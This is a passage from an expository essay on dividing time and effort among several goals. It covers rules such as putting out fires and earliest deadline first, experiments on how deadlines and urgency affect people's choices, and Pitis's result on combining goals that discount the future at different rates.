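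The theorem does not tell the researcher what to do about her three activities. If they all start at 20 points and she keeps putting out fires, they sink together by about 0.1 points a week and last roughly 200 weeks. If she gives up the journal, it fails after about 20 weeks, but the laboratory and the course can go on growing. In fact she could sustain any two of the three. Someone who means to retire in three years might sensibly keep all of them going until then. Otherwise she has to decide which one she can best do without, and for that she has to compare the value of her goals after all. (Getting better at the work could also make the set sustainable.)

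### Fixed shares and favourites

An agent could instead divide its time in constant proportions, whatever happens, or always attend to the activity that is doing best. The researcher's laboratory and course fare very differently under these rules:

| Rule | Time on laboratory | Time on course | Laboratory's weekly growth | Course's weekly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting out fires | 37.5% | 62.5% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
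| Half her time on each | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| Always the best performer (laboratory ahead) | 100% | 0% | 3 | −2 |

The two levels together grow by 1 point a week in every row, so someone who cared only about the total would have no reason to prefer one rule over another. But if she gives each activity half her time, the course doesn't grow on average, and chance fluctuations will eventually bring it to zero.

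Dividing her time in fixed shares works if she gives the laboratory more than 25 but less than 50 per cent. At exactly 37.5 per cent, both activities grow as fast as they do when she puts out fires. But to find that figure she has to know all four rates, and she would have to find it again if any of them changed. Fixed shares also don't allow for bad luck, since a course that has had several poor weeks gets no extra help.

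Staying with whichever activity is doing best is much worse. Each week the activity she attends to rises and the other falls, so the gap widens and she eventually stops switching. If the course starts at 20 points, it lasts about ten weeks. The rule makes sense only when one success is enough, as it may be for someone trying out several business ideas.

An agent can fail even with a good rule, and its chance of surviving depends heavily on its starting level. Radner proves this for an agent with a single activity that it works on only when performance has slipped. If the activity grows in the long run, the probability of ever failing shrinks exponentially as the starting level rises. As a rough illustration, suppose an activity rises a point with probability 0.6 each week and otherwise falls a point. Its chance of ever reaching zero is 13 per cent from a level of 5, 1.7 per cent from 10 and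 0.03 per cent from 20. An agent that has survived for a long time has probably reached a high level, so most of the danger comes early.

### A long-term project with interruptions

Putting out fires treats all activities alike. Seshadri and Shapira (2001), in *Managerial Allocation of Time and Effort*, instead consider a manager who has to keep several short-term processes above a critical level while she advances one long-term project at a target rate. A process rises one level with probability u in a period when she attends to it, and falls one level with probability d in a period when she does not. Holding it steady therefore takes d/(u + d) of her time. If switching costs nothing, she can succeed if and only if the time left over is enough for the project:

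1 − Σ dᵢ/(uᵢ + dᵢ) ≥ (d₀ + a₀)/(u₀ + d₀),

where the sum covers the short-term processes, the subscript 0 refers to the project, and a₀ is its target rate of growth.

In most of the examples, an easy process (u = 0.25, d = 0.02) takes 7.4 per cent of the manager's time and a harder one (u = 0.15, d = 0.02) takes 11.8 per cent. One process of each kind leaves her 81 per cent for the project, two of each leave 62 per cent, and four of each leave 23 per cent. If the project rises and falls like an easy process and she wants it to grow by 0.05 levels per period, it needs 26 per cent of her time. She has enough time for that with four short-term processes but not with eight.

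Seshadri and Shapira set a weaker requirement than survival. A short-term process may fall below its critical level, as long as the manager can always bring every process back above its critical level in an expected time below some fixed limit. This standard suits an overflowing inbox better than a company's cash.

An extension of the model includes a fixed loss of progress on the project each time a short-term process calls the manager away, because she has to recover her train of thought when she returns to a hard problem. How she handles the short-term work therefore matters. One method, similar to a thermostat, is to work on a short-term process until it reaches an upper threshold, then leave it alone until it has fallen H levels to a lower one. Interruptions then come once every H/u + H/d periods on average. With one easy process, that is every 54 periods if H is 1 and every 270 if H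 is 5.

If each interruption sets the project back by five levels, the project grows by 0.14 levels per period when H is 1 and by 0.21 when H is 5, compared with 0.23 if interruptions cause no setback. So the manager should build up some slack in the short-term process before she leaves it. Such setbacks also limit the theorem about putting out fires, which assumes that switching carries no penalty. Seshadri and Shapira report a result by Michael Rothschild that the rule may no longer be good enough when there is a penalty, and that the agent then has to work on each activity for longer at a time.

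They also warn that a larger H makes the length of the manager's uninterrupted spells more variable, which could matter if some spells are too short to be useful. With a single short-term process, though, such spells become rarer as H grows, because the average length and the variance both grow in proportion to H. In the example, recovering five levels takes about 20 periods of work. A third of the spells are that short or shorter when H is 1, but fewer than one in 20,000 are when H is 5. The warning matters more when there are many short-term processes, because any one of them can end a spell.

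Seshadri and Shapira set up simulations of twelve rules for handling interruptions, which differ, for example, in whether the manager returns to the project as soon as no process needs attention or only after she has raised them all to their upper thresholds. They single out continuous improvement, a modified form of putting out fires. The manager sets targets for the short-term processes that rise with the logarithm of time, and plans her work on the project in blocks of fixed length. After each block or interruption, she works on whichever process is furthest behind its target until they have all caught up. The targets rise so slowly that they are only twice as high after 10,000 periods as after 100, and the share of her time that the extra work takes shrinks toward zero. But the slack accumulates, and emergencies become rarer. Seshadri and Shapira call the rule nearly optimal for keeping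 the time for the project predictable, although much of its benefit comes in the very long run.

### Tasks that matter even when nobody attends to them

In these models, the level of a short-term activity matters mainly because it might fall too low. Often, though, the level matters in every period, as when a household pays its phone bill and its insurance every month, whichever of them it is trying to reduce. In *On the Optimal Scheduling of Attention*, Eliaz, Fershtman and Frug (2021) derive the best policy for an agent that receives a payoff from every task in every period but can attend to only one. To get this result, they assume that a task changes only while the agent attends to it, so neglect forgoes an improvement but does no damage. They note that Radner and Rothschild compared several rules of thumb by their chances of survival and did not look for an optimum.

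If the agent's payoff is the sum of what the tasks yield, the best policy is again an index rule like Gittins's. The agent can find each task's index by crediting the task with all the later benefits of the work done on it. For example, a household with a discount factor of 0.9 per month might be able to cut its insurance bill by $10 a month with two months of effort, and its phone bill by $4 a month with one month of effort. A permanent saving of $10 a month is worth $100 when it begins, and one of $4 is worth $40, so the household can treat the insurance as a project that pays $100 after two months and the phone bill as one that pays $40 after one month. Their Gittins indices are 42.6 and 36, so the household should deal with the insurance first. That order is worth $110.2, and the reverse order is worth $108.9.

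The payoff may instead be the product of the tasks' outputs, as when a device is useful only if it is both fast and accurate. With a speed of 1 and an accuracy of 4, one more unit of speed raises the product from 4 to 8, while one more unit of accuracy raises it only to 5. The agent therefore has a reason to work on its weakest task even if nothing is about to fail. Eliaz and colleagues show that the exact policy, which is more complicated, gives priority to any task whose output would rise with further work, even after discounting for the time the work takes. At a discount factor of 0.9, a one-period improvement from 4 to 5 qualifies, because 0.9 × 5 is more than 4, but an improvement from 10 to 11 does not.

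### Goals that never look urgent

The usual complaint about putting out fires is that distant goals never look urgent, so they never get attention. Seshadri and Shapira quote Henry Mintzberg, who concluded in a 1973 book on how managers work that a manager "is driven to focus on what is current and tangible".

Whether the complaint is right depends on how the agent scores its goals. Suppose the researcher gives up the journal and returns to her book, which gains 1 point in a week when she works on it and loses almost nothing in a week when she does not. If the book starts with the same score as the laboratory and the course, it soon has the lowest score of the three, only because the other two are rising. In the long run, she works on it about one week in six.

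But she may score each activity by how far it is from trouble. With two years until its deadline, the book scores 100, while the laboratory and the course score 20. Their scores rise by half a point a week, so they would take 160 weeks to reach the book's score, and the book is due in 104. The formula for long-run shares still holds, but she would not work on the book until about a year after its deadline. If the book's score falls as the deadline approaches, she will work on it sooner, though perhaps with too few weeks left to write it.

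The book loses time to unnecessary improvements as well as to urgent work. Maintaining the laboratory and the course takes three quarters of her time, and if she always turns to the most urgent task, she spends the remaining quarter improving them further. If she satisficed, leaving them alone whenever they were good enough, she would have 26 weeks for the book over the two years. This works only if she has time to spare. With the journal as well, the short-term work would take more than all her time, leaving none for the book however she ordered it.

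She could also measure her progress on the book against a schedule, so that neglecting it counts as falling behind. If the book needs 20 weeks of work in 104, each week of neglect puts her 0.19 weeks behind and each week of work puts her 0.81 weeks ahead. Keeping to the schedule then takes 19 per cent of her time, which she can spare. But she has to estimate how long the book will take, and part of the appeal of putting out fires was that it required no forecasts. She should probably also work on the book in whole weeks. Seshadri and Shapira cite an experiment by Speier and colleagues in which interruptions worsened people's decisions on complex tasks but improved them on simple ones.

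## Choosing between goals with different deadlines

A schedule shows the researcher when she has fallen behind on her book, but not which task to do first when several are due on different days. Computer scientists have solved a simple version of this problem exactly. In this version, the agent knows how much work each task needs, works on one task at a time, and can pause and resume a task without loss, roughly as a single computer processor can. The agent should always work on the unfinished task due soonest. This rule, called earliest deadline first, meets every deadline if any order of work can.

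### Earliest deadline first

Suppose that on Monday morning the researcher has a form, a review and a set of slides to finish by the end of the week. The fourth column of the table shows the day she finishes each one if she follows the rule. The last column shows the days if a colleague has also asked her for a favour that takes two days and is due on Tuesday.

| Task | Days of work | Due at the end of | Finished, without the favour | Finished, with the favour |
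|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour | 2 | Tuesday | – | Tuesday |
| Form | 1 | Wednesday | Monday | Wednesday |
| Review | 2 | Thursday | Wednesday | Friday (late) |
| Slides | 2 | Friday | Friday | Tuesday of the next week (late) |

Without the favour, she finishes everything on time. If she started with the slides and finished them on Tuesday, she would have two days left for three days of work due by Thursday, and would miss a deadline.

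No other order can do better. If an order meets every deadline but puts a day on the slides before a day on the form, she can swap the two days and finish the form no later than before. The work on the slides moves to a day she had planned to spend on the form, which is before the form's deadline and therefore before the slides' later deadline. By repeating such swaps, she can turn any order that meets every deadline into earliest deadline first without missing any.

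As long as there is time to finish every task by its deadline, the researcher can follow the rule knowing only which task is due next. She does not need to know how long each task will take or what it is worth, because she does not have to give up one for another.

With the favour, she has five days of work due by Thursday and only four days to do it, so she must miss at least one deadline. If she follows the earliest-deadline-first rule, she misses two. She would do better to turn down the favour or abandon the review, since either would let her finish the other three tasks on time. To choose between those plans, she has to compare what the favour and the review are worth, and the rule ignores that.

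### Goals that share a deadline

If two goals have the same deadline, the rule does not distinguish between them. Schmidt and DeShon (2007), in *What to Do?*, studied how people divide their time between such goals. Participants drew up class schedules, one student at a time, for two fictitious colleges. New students arrived unpredictably, and the goal for each college was to have every student scheduled when time ran out. People generally worked on the college with more students waiting, but as the deadline approached they switched to the one with fewer. When only one of the two goals carried an incentive, people divided their time largely according to their progress on that goal.

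The reversal probably depends on what people think they can still achieve. *On the pursuit of multiple goals with different deadlines* (Ballard, Vancouver and Neal, 2018) cites a later study by Schmidt and Dolis in which people often favoured the goal that was further behind when they expected to reach both, and the goal closer to completion when they did not. Expectations also matter outside scheduling tasks. *Dynamics of multiple-goal pursuit* (Louro, Pieters and Zeelenberg, 2007) reports a diary study and two experiments in which changes in how likely people thought they were to succeed led them to work harder, coast, give up or switch goals.

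*A Formal, Computational Theory of Multiple-Goal Pursuit* (Vancouver, Weinhardt and Schmidt, 2010) models such choices and reproduces the reversal in simulations. In its multiple-goal pursuit model, the agent multiplies its distance from each goal, such as the number of students still waiting, by the time it expects each unit to take. This gives the time required, TR. The agent also uses the time available before the deadline, TA.

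From these figures it makes two judgments about each goal. Valence is how much it matters to work on the goal now, and equals the distance multiplied by the goal's importance. Expectancy is the agent's estimate of the chance that it will reach the goal. In the version that Ballard and colleagues use, expectancy is

E = 1 / (1 + exp[−s(TA − TR)]).

Expectancy is 0.5 when the time available equals the time required, close to 1 when there is plenty of time, and close to 0 when there is far too little. The parameter s is the agent's time sensitivity, which determines how sharply expectancy changes around the midpoint. The agent multiplies valence by expectancy and tends to work on the goal with the higher product. It then repeats the calculation, because the distance and the time available have both changed.

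Suppose two equally important goals share a deadline, one needs 10 more weeks of work and the other needs 5, and s is 0.5. With 20 weeks left, the products are 9.9 and 5.0 weeks of work, so the agent works on the goal that needs 10 weeks. With only 6 weeks left and the same work still to do, the products are 1.2 and 3.1, so the agent works on the goal that needs 5.

### Goals with different deadlines

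In this model, a nearer deadline can only make a goal less attractive, because it lowers expectancy and leaves the distance unchanged. Ballard and colleagues point out that this conflicts with much other research, in which people value rewards more when they come sooner and work harder when time is short. Logging crews, for instance, worked harder under time pressure.

They therefore changed the model in two ways. The first change bases valence on time pressure, the time a goal still requires divided by the time left:

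V = importance × TR/TA.

The second adds hyperbolic discounting, so that the value of working on a goal now is

U = (V × E) / (1 + k × TA).

Here a higher discount parameter k means steeper discounting, and k = 0 means no discounting. This differs from a discount factor, where 1 means no discounting and lower values mean steeper discounting. Hyperbolic discounting can also lead an agent to make plans that it later abandons.

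The two models can favour opposite goals. Suppose that an agent has two equally important goals, each 90 units away, and makes 6 units of progress on a goal in each week it works on it. Each goal then needs 15 weeks. One is due in 20 weeks and the other in 30. With s = 0.2 and k = 0.05, chosen for illustration, the figures are as follows:

| | Due in 20 weeks | Due in 30 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Expectancy | 0.731 | 0.953 |
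| Old model: distance × expectancy | 65.8 | 85.7 |
| Time pressure | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| New model: time pressure × expectancy, discounted | 0.274 | 0.191 |

The old model favours the goal with the later deadline, while the new model favours the one with the earlier deadline. In this example, the change to time pressure is enough to reverse the preference. Discounting alone would not reverse it, because the old model's values would then be 32.9 and 34.3.

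The agent can meet both deadlines, since the 30 weeks of work fit exactly into the 30 weeks available, but only if it spends 15 of the first 20 weeks on the earlier goal. If it follows the old model week by week, it spends the first twelve weeks on the later goal, and by the end of week six it can no longer finish the earlier one on time. If it follows the new model, it spends nine weeks on the earlier goal and then switches back and forth between the two, finishing the earlier goal in week 20 and the later one in week 30. Under the earliest-deadline-first rule, it would finish the earlier goal in week 15, leaving five weeks before the deadline in case something went wrong.

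The new model can also give a higher value to the goal with the later deadline. If each goal needed 30 weeks, the values would be 0.089 for the goal due in 20 weeks and 0.200 for the goal due in 30. Deadline pressure would be greater for the nearer goal, but the agent would be unlikely to reach it in time.

### The crop experiments

Ballard and colleagues tested the models on undergraduates who managed two crops at a time on a simulated farm. In each simulated week, participants pressed a key to water one crop. They tried to have each crop at its target height by the end of its growing season. In the basic version, watered crops grew by an average of 6 cm a week and unwatered crops by an average of zero, with random variation in both cases. One crop always had a 30-week season and 90 cm left to grow, while the psychologists varied these values for the other crop.

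A participant might have watered the crop with the shorter season first because she expected to be free to water the other one afterwards. To remove this motive, Ballard and colleagues replaced any crop whose season ended early with a new crop that had a 10-week season and the same time pressure as the one it replaced.

| Experiment | Participants | What varied | When people watered the crop more |
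|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | Deadline (10 to 50 weeks) and distance (30 to 150 cm) | When its deadline was shorter, except at 150 cm, where the effect was slightly reversed |
| 2 | 36 | The same, but with growth rates adjusted to keep time pressure equal | When its deadline was shorter and, to a small extent, when it had further to grow |
| 3 | 42 | Deadline and time pressure | When its deadline was shorter. At short deadlines, also when time pressure was moderate rather than very low or very high |
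| 4 | 52 | Deadline, distance and time pressure | When its deadline was shorter and, to a small extent, when it had further to grow |

The exceptions make sense. In the first experiment, a crop with 150 cm left to grow needed about 25 weeks of water, so a participant had almost no chance of saving it if the deadline was 10 or 20 weeks away. In the third experiment, a crop under very high time pressure would fall well short even if she watered it every week, while a crop under moderate pressure needed water only every other week to just reach its target.

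In the second experiment, people still favoured shorter deadlines when time pressure was equal, which is the best evidence that time pressure is not the whole explanation. Ballard and colleagues fitted four models to all the data, and the model with both discounting and time pressure best explained the choices of 123 of the 178 participants. The model with discounting alone was best for 25 people, the one with time pressure alone for 15, and the original for 15. Sixteen of the 25 were in the second experiment, where the two models with discounting were hard to tell apart.

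Whether the extra term measures discounting is less clear. A crop due in 50 weeks was only 50 key presses away, so ordinary impatience is an unlikely reason to neglect it. People may have paid more attention to the nearer deadline. The fitted value of k does not settle the question, because although individuals could differ widely, a very narrow prior nearly fixed the typical value in advance, at about 1 per simulated week.

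Even with replacement crops, participants also had a good reason to water the more urgent crop first. In the second experiment, every crop needed water for about half of its season. A participant with a 10-week crop and the 30-week crop could water the 10-week crop for five weeks, then the 30-week crop for five weeks, and repeat this with each replacement. Earliest deadline first recommends this schedule, which would have saved every crop, barring bad luck. Ballard and colleagues did not calculate the best policy for their game, so the experiments show what people favoured but not how often that choice was wrong.

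### Comparing people with the best plan

In *Departures From Optimality When Pursuing Multiple Approach or Avoidance Goals*, Ballard, Yeo and colleagues (2016) did calculate the best policy for a simpler game, in which both goals had the same deadline. They worked backward from the last round, as Simon did for the sale of a house. Twenty participants each played 144 games of 11 to 24 rounds. In half the games, the two goals were to collect ten blue points and ten green points. In each round, participants chose which colour to favour. They then had an 80 per cent chance of a point in that colour and, independently, a 20 per cent chance of a point in the other. They knew these probabilities and received 3 pence for each goal they reached.

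The best choice depends on the time left as well as the score. Suppose a participant needs one more blue point and two more green ones. In the last round she should favour blue, which gives her an 80 per cent chance of reaching that goal, because she can no longer reach the green goal. With two rounds left, either colour gives her the same expected number of goals, 1.10. With three rounds left, she should favour green, which gives her an expected 1.65 goals, compared with 1.61 for blue. So a perfectly rational player also starts with the goal that is further behind and turns to the nearer one when time runs short, much as Schmidt and DeShon's participants did.

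In the other half of the games, participants started with more points than they needed and tried not to fall below ten in either colour. They received an extra £4.32 at the start and lost 3 pence of it for each goal they failed. The problem was much the same, since a round without losing a point counted as a success. But participants favoured the goal in the worse position about 65 per cent of the time when they were trying not to lose points, compared with about 45 per cent when they were trying to gain them.

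In the study's regressions, people's odds of favouring the goal in the worse position were roughly 60 per cent lower than the optimal policy's when they were trying to gain points, and roughly 20 per cent higher when they were trying to avoid losses. Ballard, Yeo and colleagues had predicted this pattern from prospect theory, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. Favouring the goal in the better position is the cautious choice because it makes reaching at least one goal more likely, while favouring the other gives a better chance of reaching both. However, the difference from the optimal policy was much larger in the games about gains, and the whole experiment had only 20 participants.

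Other explanations are possible. People may underestimate their chance of reaching both goals when they are trying to gain points and overestimate it when they are trying to avoid losses. Or reaching the first goal may satisfy them more than reaching the second. In that case, a player who secures one goal earns less money than she could, but she is not making a mistake about how to get what she wants.

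### Working harder under a deadline

A deadline can also change how much effort a person is willing to make. Most experiments find that people avoid effort unless they are paid enough. In *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline*, Pisauro, Pollicino and colleagues (2026) had participants choose, in each of eight trials, between an easier squeeze of a hand grip for more coins and a harder squeeze for fewer coins. Harder squeezes moved participants further toward a goal, and they kept the coins only if they reached it by the eighth trial.

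Pisauro and colleagues define deadline pressure as the work remaining divided by the time remaining, essentially the same ratio as time pressure. If a participant has 60 units of progress left to make in six trials, the pressure is 10 units per trial. If she makes no progress on the next trial, it rises to 12. In an experiment with 30 people and a replication with 15, participants chose the harder squeeze more often when pressure was higher. The same was true in an online version with 40 people, who clicked a button rapidly instead of squeezing a grip. A regression that included this ratio fit choices better than regressions that included progress or time left separately, which supports the use of time pressure in the newer model of goal pursuit.

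The same people avoided effort in an ordinary task with no goal. Pisauro and colleagues fitted a standard model of effort to both tasks in the first experiment. Effort reduced the value of a reward for every participant in the ordinary task, but for only one in the task with the deadline. In the model that best fitted the deadline task, effort added to an option's value in proportion to the pressure. This model predicted 74 per cent of choices in that experiment. Once people had reached a goal, they went back to avoiding effort.

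People probably wanted the progress that squeezing the grip brought, rather than the squeezing itself. In a fourth experiment, with 30 people, progress required no effort, and participants choosing between more reward and more progress still responded to deadline pressure. Someone who has collected 30 coins and needs one more hard squeeze to reach the goal does well to give up 3 coins for it, since otherwise she loses all 30. In a rival model, pressure lowers the value of a reward because the participant may miss the goal and lose the reward. This model came second overall and was the best for a few people.

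In the first experiment, people who were more sensitive to pressure reached more of their goals and reached them earlier. They often took the harder option on the first trial, which kept the pressure from building up. Only the online experiment measured daily fatigue, and people who reported more of it were less sensitive to pressure. All the participants had only one goal at a time, so the experiments do not show whether a person with several goals would find the extra effort by resting less or by taking it from a goal with a later deadline.

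### The mere urgency effect

In all of these tasks, people had some reason to attend to the deadline. In *The Mere Urgency Effect*, Zhu, Yang and Hsee (2018) studied deadlines that gave people no such reason. They note that an urgent task can be the sensible choice when it is easier, when its reward is more certain or more immediate, or when a person plans to do the important task afterwards. They designed their experiments to show a preference for urgency that none of these reasons explains.

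In one experiment, 124 people chose between writing a product review that earned three chocolates and one that earned five, the *Press Herald* reported. Almost everyone chose five. Another group had a similar choice, but one review was due within 10 minutes and the other within 24 hours. The review with the longer deadline always earned more. Participants knew that the work would take only three minutes, so even the short deadline left them plenty of time, according to Government Executive (2018). More people nevertheless chose the smaller reward when it came with the short deadline. In another version, people gave up a $25 gift card for one worth $20.

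A participant loses nothing by having 24 hours instead of 10 minutes, because she can still start at once. She can do the less urgent task whenever she could have done the urgent one, and earn more for it. This makes choosing the urgent task much harder to defend than watering the crop that is due sooner. Someone who expects to keep putting the work off might want a deadline that forces her to do it now, but that seems a strange reason to give up pay when the work takes three minutes.

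Zhu and colleagues think that the short window draws people's attention to the time they have and away from the reward. The effect was stronger in people who thought of themselves as generally busy (Medical Xpress, 2018). All five experiments come from one team, and a direct replication by others would make the result more convincing. Research from another group is consistent with it, but used a different kind of task. In *Pursuing Multiple Goals under Time Pressure*, Alister, Ballard and Herbert (2021) gave people little time to think in a game with several goals, and most of them used a simple rule based on deadlines. *The impact of cognitive resource constraints on goal prioritization* (2024) extends the finding to people whose attention was divided. The most common rule gave deadlines too much weight relative to the goals' difficulty and their value to the participants.

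### Which of these choices are mistakes?

Turning to the nearer goal as a shared deadline approaches is often the best thing to do, as the example with blue and green points shows. Starting with the goal that is due sooner, a rule known as earliest deadline first, is also excellent if an agent has time for everything, and it requires only one comparison. An agent that is short of thinking time could reasonably use it, and people rely on deadlines more when they have less time to think. This is better evidence for resource rationality than a penalty for thinking that a modeller chooses afterwards, because the experimenters themselves limited the thinking time. But it only shows that people simplify when they have less time to think, not that they choose the best available simplification.

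The same rule works poorly when there is too much to do. If the researcher accepts the favour and works strictly by deadline, she finishes it and the form but misses the deadlines for both the review and the slides. She could avoid this by adding up the work due by each date before she starts. If it exceeds the time available, she should first decide what to drop, then apply the rule to the rest. People who are already overloaded are the least likely to have time for that calculation, which is one reason to expect them to make mistakes.

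The effect of describing the same points as gains or losses is harder to justify. Limited thinking time may explain why people don't calculate the optimum, but it does not by itself explain why they err in one direction for gains and in the other for losses. But the errors may cost very little. A participant who favours blue instead of green with three rounds left loses an average of 0.04 of a goal, or about a tenth of a penny, which would hardly justify the effort of working out the better choice. Ballard, Yeo and colleagues acknowledge that expected value may be the wrong standard for people with a limited ability to calculate. They used it because nobody knows how to measure that ability well enough to calculate a better standard.

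Some apparent mistakes may also reflect what people want. Ballard, Farrell and Neal (2017), in *Quantifying the psychological value of goal achievement*, note that people may give up money to improve their chance of reaching a goal. A person who takes satisfaction in finishing things has a reason to make that trade. That satisfaction would not justify choosing three chocolates over five, since both tasks end in a finished review.

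Prystawski and colleagues (2020) found that in a more complicated, changing environment, people pursued goals much less efficiently than an optimal agent would. Models with limited attention and planning described their behaviour better than either the optimal model or rules of thumb that left out those limits. The limits may include how far ahead people look. *Dynamic integration of forward planning and heuristic preferences during multiple goal pursuit* cites a study of two assets in which a model with a planning horizon of 7.5 trials fitted people's choices best, although the optimal horizon was 20.

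The researcher's most likely mistake is still to neglect the book. In Ballard and colleagues' new model, a distant deadline lowers the value of working on a goal, even if the agent has to keep the same pace to reach it. Suppose the book needs 20 weeks of work and is due in 100, and s and k are still 0.2 and 0.05. Working on the book has a value of 0.033. A routine task that needs one week and is due in ten has a value of 0.057, so she would do the routine task first. Now suppose she divides the book into ten chapters of two weeks each and makes the first due in ten weeks. The time pressure is still 0.2, but the value of working on the chapter is 0.11, so she would do it before the routine task.

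Ballard and colleagues recommend intermediate deadlines of this kind, or blocks of time set aside for the long project. In *The Mere Deadline Effect*, Zhu and colleagues (2019) found that people given a longer deadline inferred that the goal was harder, even when the deadline's length was incidental. If that applies to the book, ten-week chapter deadlines may also make the work look less daunting than a single two-year deadline would. But the chapter deadlines will work only if she treats them as real, and nobody else will know if she misses one.

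## Combining goals that discount the future at different rates

A researcher may set herself a chapter deadline on Monday and ignore it on Thursday. This can happen even if she discounts each goal consistently, as long as she discounts some goals more steeply than others.

### Work and play

Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, describes an agent that chooses each day between work and play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and each day of delay multiplies that value by 0.5, because the agent cares mostly about playing today. A day of work is worth 0.3, but its discount factor is 0.9, because the benefits of work come later anyway and one more day makes little difference. The agent values a plan by adding its discounted play and work.

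| Plan | Play | Work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play today and tomorrow, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow on. Today, play is worth 0.5 and work 0.3. Viewed from today, play tomorrow is worth 0.25 and work tomorrow 0.27, so the agent plans to work tomorrow and, by the same comparison, every day after that. When tomorrow comes, play is again worth 0.5 and work 0.3, so the agent plays and puts off work for another day. If it decides afresh each day, it always plays, which is the worst plan in the table. This is called time inconsistency, because the agent later prefers to depart from the plan it preferred today, though it has learned nothing new.

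An agent that cares about both work and play can change its mind, because the balance between the two goals depends on how far away a day is. If it cared about only one of them, it would never change its mind, because each day of delay would shrink everything it cared about in the same proportion.

Foresight alone does not help either. Suppose the agent realises that it will play every day from tomorrow on. Playing today is still worth 0.5 and working 0.3, because today's choice does not change tomorrow's. The agent would do better if it believed that playing today would lead it to play every day afterwards, because it would then be choosing between always working, worth 3.00, and always playing, worth 1.00.

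### Why no single discount factor will do

Pitis proves that the problem is general, starting from conditions that one might want any combination of goals to meet. The combined preferences must obey the usual axioms of expected utility. For example, they must be transitive, and mixing each of two prospects with the same chance of a third must not change which of the two the agent prefers. They must also be dynamically consistent, which means that taking today's action does not change which of two continuations the agent prefers. Pareto indifference requires the agent to be indifferent between two prospects if they are equally good by every goal. The last two conditions are technical. The method of combining goals must work for any goals that are individually consistent, whatever their discount factors, and every goal must be able to affect the result.

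The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that expected utility and Pareto indifference imply that the value of a prospect is a weighted sum of its values for the separate goals, with fixed weights. Expected utility and dynamic consistency imply that the value of a plan is today's reward plus a discount factor times the value of what follows. These two results conflict when the goals discount the future at different rates.

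Take two continuations that the agent could follow from tomorrow. Let ΔV₁ and ΔV₂ be the differences between them for goals 1 and 2, as measured tomorrow, and let w₁ and w₂ be the weights. Today's reward is the same either way and cancels out. According to the weighted sum, the difference between the continuations as seen from today is

w₁γ₁ΔV₁ + w₂γ₂ΔV₂,

because each goal applies its own discount factor. According to the recursive formula, the difference is

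γ(w₁ΔV₁ + w₂ΔV₂),

where γ is the combined discount factor. The two expressions must be equal for every pair of continuations. If goal 2 is indifferent between the continuations, ΔV₂ is zero and γ must equal γ₁. If goal 1 is indifferent, γ must equal γ₂. In the example, the combined discount factor would have to be 0.5 and 0.9 at once.

Suppose one continuation offers 1 more unit of play and 0.8 fewer units of work than another, as measured tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent will prefer the first continuation by 0.2. Today, however, the extra play counts for 0.5 and the lost work for 0.72, so the agent prefers the second by 0.22.

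The theorem already allows the discount factor to vary with the state and the action, so letting it vary does not remove the conflict. The conflict disappears if all the goals have the same discount factor, but an agent often has no control over that, especially when it serves several people. Pitis gives the example of a household robot that works for a married couple, who may well discount the future at different rates.

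### Remembering the plan

The theorem assumes that the agent's preferences about the future do not depend on the past. Without this assumption, an agent can meet all the conditions by multiplying each goal's weight by that goal's discount factor after each step. If play and work both start with a weight of 1, they have weights of 0.5 and 0.9 on the second day. A day of play then counts for 0.25 and a day of work for 0.27. These are the figures the agent used when it made its plan, so it chooses work, as planned.

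The combined reward is no longer Markovian, since the same day of play in the same circumstances earns 0.5 on the first day and 0.25 on the second. The agent therefore needs some memory, but one number per goal is enough, the factor by which that goal's weight has changed so far. Storing the whole history would be impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. When the discount factors are constant, as they are here, the numbers depend only on how many days ago the agent made its plan.

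To remain consistent in this way, the agent must follow its first-day preferences on every later day. After ten days, the weight of play relative to work has fallen to 1/357 of its initial value. The agent would then take a day off only if a day of play were worth more than 107, or over 200 times its usual value. Someone who adopted the same scheme as a student would still be following the student's priorities at fifty. Pitis regards this as a strong case against using dynamic consistency to settle long-term policy, and proposes two compromises.

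In N-step commitment, the agent follows its plan for N days and then resets the weights. In the example, it plays on the first day of each period and works on the others. Longer commitments are better from the viewpoint of the day on which the agent makes them:

| Length of commitment | What the agent does | Value on the first day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | Always plays | 1.00 |
| 7 days | Plays one day in 7 | 2.93 |
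| 10 days | Plays one day in 10 | 3.04 |
| 30 days | Plays one day in 30 | 3.19 |
| For ever | Plays once | 3.20 |

A weekly plan is slightly worse than working every day, and nine days is the shortest commitment that is better. Extending the commitment beyond a month adds little, because on the first day the agent gives hardly any weight to what happens after that.

Historical discounting weakens the influence of the past gradually. Each day, the agent sets a goal's weight to

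η × (yesterday's weight × γᵢ/γ) + (1 − η) × (the weight it would give the goal if it were starting today),

where η is between 0 and 1. With η = 1 the agent never departs from its first plan, and with η = 0 it decides afresh every day. Pitis leaves open how to set the combined discount factor γ. If we set it to 0.9, the higher of the two factors in the example, an agent with η above 0.9 plays once and then always works. With η = 0.8 it plays for two days first, and with η below 0.6 it never gets round to working.

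This method has a clear advantage when preferences change. In another of Pitis's examples, the agent's preference shifts over the first ten days from daily play to an occasional day off, which is worth 0.5 only if the agent has not played in the previous nine days. With η = 0, the agent plays for five days and then one day in ten, a plan worth 2.64 when evaluated on the first day. With η = 0.98, it plays once, works for 50 days, and then takes one day off in ten. Evaluated on the first day, this plan is worth 3.198, only slightly less than the 3.200 for η = 1, where the agent never takes another day off. With η = 0.98, the agent also gets the days off it later wants.

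### Groups and averages

A group whose members discount the future at different rates has the same difficulty as an agent whose goals do. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv study people who must choose one stream of consumption for all of them. Unless they all have the same time preferences, any Pareto efficient method of combining their utility functions must be time inconsistent or make one person a dictator. A method is Pareto efficient if it never picks an option when another would be better for someone and worse for nobody. If the group maximises the sum of its members' utilities, it must also be biased toward the present.

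We can see the bias by averaging two people with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.5. Each has a constant discount rate, of 11 per cent per period for the patient person and 100 per cent for the impatient one. Their average does not:

| Delay in periods | Weight for the patient person | Weight for the impatient person | Average weight | Discount rate over the next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
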